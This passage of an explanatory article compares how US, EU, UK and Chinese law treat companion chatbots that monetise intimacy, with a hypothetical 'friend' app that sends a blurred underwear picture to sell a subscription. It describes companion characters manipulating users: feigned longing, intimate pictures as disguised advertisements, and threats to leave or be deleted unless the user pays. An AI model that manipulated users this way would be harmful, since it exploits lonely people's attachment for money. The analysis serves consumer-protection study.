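| Sendit | The company, as the government alleges | The sender's identity | Pending in November 2025 |
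| Replika | The chatbot or its app, as the advocacy groups allege | A "romantic" picture | No announced FTC action |

In the three government cases, people paid because they thought a real person was interested in them. A user who pays for a companion's selfie usually doesn't believe this and often gets the picture. JDI's settlement shows how important that belief was, because its remedy was to tell people that the admirers were virtual. Most companion apps already tell users that their companions are virtual. Under the reasoning in these cases, an honest label would remove most of the deception without changing the sales method.

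### What the newer laws forbid

Lawmakers have written rules for companion chatbots since 2025, mostly after reports of suicides and of sexual conversations with minors. The table compares these rules with older EU law and the UK's online safety law. It includes a Chinese draft from December 2025, and the final rules may be worded differently.

| Law | Disclosure | Minors and sexual content | Manipulative engagement | Pressure to buy |
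|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could be misled | Measures against explicit images and against urging known minors to have sex | No general ban | None |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Notice at the start, then every three hours | None | None | None |
| Washington's HB 2225, in force from January 2027 | Notice at the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | Bans listed techniques, for minors | Bans purchases framed as needed to keep the relationship, for minors |
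| China's draft rules | Notice that users are dealing with an AI, and a reminder after two hours | A special mode for minors | Bars design for dependence, and "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions | Parents can block spending |
| EU consumer law | Commercial purpose must be clear | No specific rule on chatbots | Only where it distorts a purchase or similar decision | Bans misleading and aggressive selling |
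| UK Online Safety Act | None for chatbots as such | Age checks for pornography | None | None |

Telling users that a chatbot is artificial does little to prevent monetized intimacy escalation. An older California law, in force since 2019, bans using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into a purchase, but a company can comply by disclosing the bot.

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This might have covered Linky's card draws, but legislators removed the requirement. The law they passed includes a private right of action, which allows injured users to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people can therefore go to court without waiting for a regulator. But they can sue only over breaches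 of the law's duties, none of which concerns prices. Mills also lists a Connecticut law, SB 5, among the measures that restrict companion platforms.

Washington's law comes closest to describing the sales pattern. The techniques it forbids with minors include praising them excessively to create attachment, simulating distress when they want to leave, imitating a romantic partnership, and asking for gifts or in-app purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

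The ban on such purchases is narrower than it looks. A character that says "I'll have to leave unless you upgrade" clearly violates it, but if a character offers to sell a new picture, the company could argue that the relationship would continue without the purchase. The ban on imitating a romantic partnership would probably cover that case for minors, but neither ban protects adults.

EU law does not need to define a companion chatbot, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers nearly everything businesses do to sell to consumers, including adults. It forbids companies from hiding the commercial purpose of a message when that purpose is not obvious from the context. It also forbids aggressive practices, which include using a position of power to pressure customers so that they can no longer decide freely. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems too, but only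 if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for one subscription.

The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design more directly, but it is not yet law.

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly concerns illegal content and children's safety. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that legislators did not write it for AI systems, and that manipulative or addictive chatbot design is not illegal under it. In June 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was investigating one larger companion service over age checks, and the government was considering limits on addictive design. The UK organisation Autonomy has asked for a ban on design features that monetise dependence, including paid "relationship upgrades".

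A separate consumer law, similar to the EU's, protects British adults. Since April 2025, the UK's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair selling without first going to court.

### A "friend" app, a blurred picture and a $70 offer

Suppose an adult installs an app whose store listing describes it as a friend for lonely evenings and does not mention romance. The app states that its characters are artificial. After three weeks, one of them writes that it has missed the user and sends a blurred picture of itself in underwear. Tapping the picture opens an offer for a one-year subscription that costs $70 and renews automatically.

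The company has probably complied with California's SB 243 in this sale. In New York, it must also repeat its notice during long sessions. Washington's law will require similar reminders from January 2027. None of these laws gives this adult a legal claim about the picture or the price.

The first of the FTC's two arguments would be that the listing was deceptive because it left out the romantic sales offer. The company would reply that the user knew about both the romance and the price before paying. But under the FTC's long-standing policy, a seller that makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. That policy fits this case well because the user became attached during the weeks when the app seemed to be only a friend. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that the description "friend" misleads people who later want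 romance.

The other argument would be unfairness, which would depend on evidence about other users. If the company's records showed that it sent such pictures mainly to users who had written about being lonely, the FTC could argue that those users could not realistically avoid the harm. Without such records, a single clear offer that the user could decline looks like ordinary marketing.

The automatic renewal is the easiest part to regulate. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US law, requires online sellers to disclose renewal terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC used it against JDI, Match and Sendit's operator. A company that meets these requirements can still use the blurred picture to sell the subscription.

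In the EU, the user's best argument is that "I missed you" was an advertisement disguised as affection. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the message hid its commercial purpose. The company would answer that the payment screen made the purpose obvious one tap later. The user could also argue that the company abused a position of power, because the app controls a relationship the user values, but this argument would be stronger if the character had kept pressing after the user refused. UK consumer law would raise much the same questions.

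The Online Safety Act would add little in this case. The cyberflashing offence it created covers people who send images of genitals, and here an app sent an underwear picture. If the app published pornographic images, it would have to check that users were adults, and this user would pass. Chen and Hiniker describe a feature on the dating app Bumble that blurs nude images and lets the recipient decide whether to view, block or report them. The app in the hypothetical instead blurs its own picture and charges to remove the blur.

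The Chinese draft would probably apply most broadly, because its ban on emotional traps protects adults and is not limited to a list of techniques. Such a broad phrase also leaves companies unsure what they may do and gives officials wide discretion.

Changing one fact at a time shows what existing rules do catch.

| Changed fact | What would then apply |
|---|---|
| The company knows that the user is 15 | Washington's limits on romance and sales pressure, from 2027, and California's rules if the images are sexually explicit |
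| The profile passes for a real woman nearby | Deception, as in the JDI case |
| The unblurred picture turns out to be an ordinary portrait | Deception about what the user is buying |
| The character says that it will be deleted unless the user pays | EU and UK rules on aggressive selling, and Washington's purchase ban if the user is a minor |
| The screen hides the yearly renewal | US rules on automatic renewal |

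Data-protection law can also lead to heavy penalties. Italy fined Luka €5 million, but that decision concerned children and personal data rather than sales to adults.

### Whether stricter rules would help

The first objection to going further is that adults should be free to choose for themselves, and American regulators have reason to take it seriously. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a "great national nanny", and Congress then cut back the agency's powers. Limits on what adults may hear from a chatbot would probably provoke a stronger reaction than limits on advertising to children did.

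This objection is persuasive against bans on romantic or erotic companions, but less so against a rule about how companies sell them. A law could require companies to mention paid romance in the store listing and let users turn off romantic sales messages, and it could forbid them from sending unrequested intimate pictures as advertisements. An adult who wanted an erotic companion could still subscribe on the first day. Regulators would also not have to decide which feelings are healthy, which was Ferguson's concern.

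Age checks also create a privacy risk. To protect minors from sexual content, a company has to find out which users are minors, and a reliable check may involve an identity document or a face scan. Companion apps already hold unusually intimate conversations, and a leak would be far worse if those conversations were linked to names. The bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner shows that such conversations can also become part of a business that is for sale.

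An outside service can reduce the privacy risk of age checks if it tells the app only that the user is over 18 and then deletes the document. California instead applied its rules for minors only to users the company knows are minors. That protects privacy better, but it gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. Rules on selling to adults avoid this problem. For example, a ban on unrequested intimate advertisements could apply to everyone and would require no age check.

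Critics also point out that users move to less strict sites. Small developers recruited many of the teenagers whom Character.AI turned away, and Meetali Jain, the director of TJLP, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the competition for these teenagers was "a race to the bottom". Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that "you can't legislate demand out of people's habits". She added that some users teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

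The evidence that users switch sites concerns restrictions on content and age, where people leave a strict site to get something it doesn't provide. Limits on sales tactics should drive away far fewer users, since few people would switch apps to see more blurred advertisements. These limits could still have an indirect effect if a company that earned less from the advertisements raised its prices or reduced free messages. Some users might then look for a cheaper app from a less scrupulous company.

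Any rule would still be hard to enforce against very small companies. A solo developer can build a companion site in three weeks and run it from another country, while an FTC investigation can take years. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online, wants chatbots to meet safety rules before they reach the public, as toys and medicines do. As part of such a check, a tester could open a new account on a companion app, tell the character they are lonely, and record when the first price appears.
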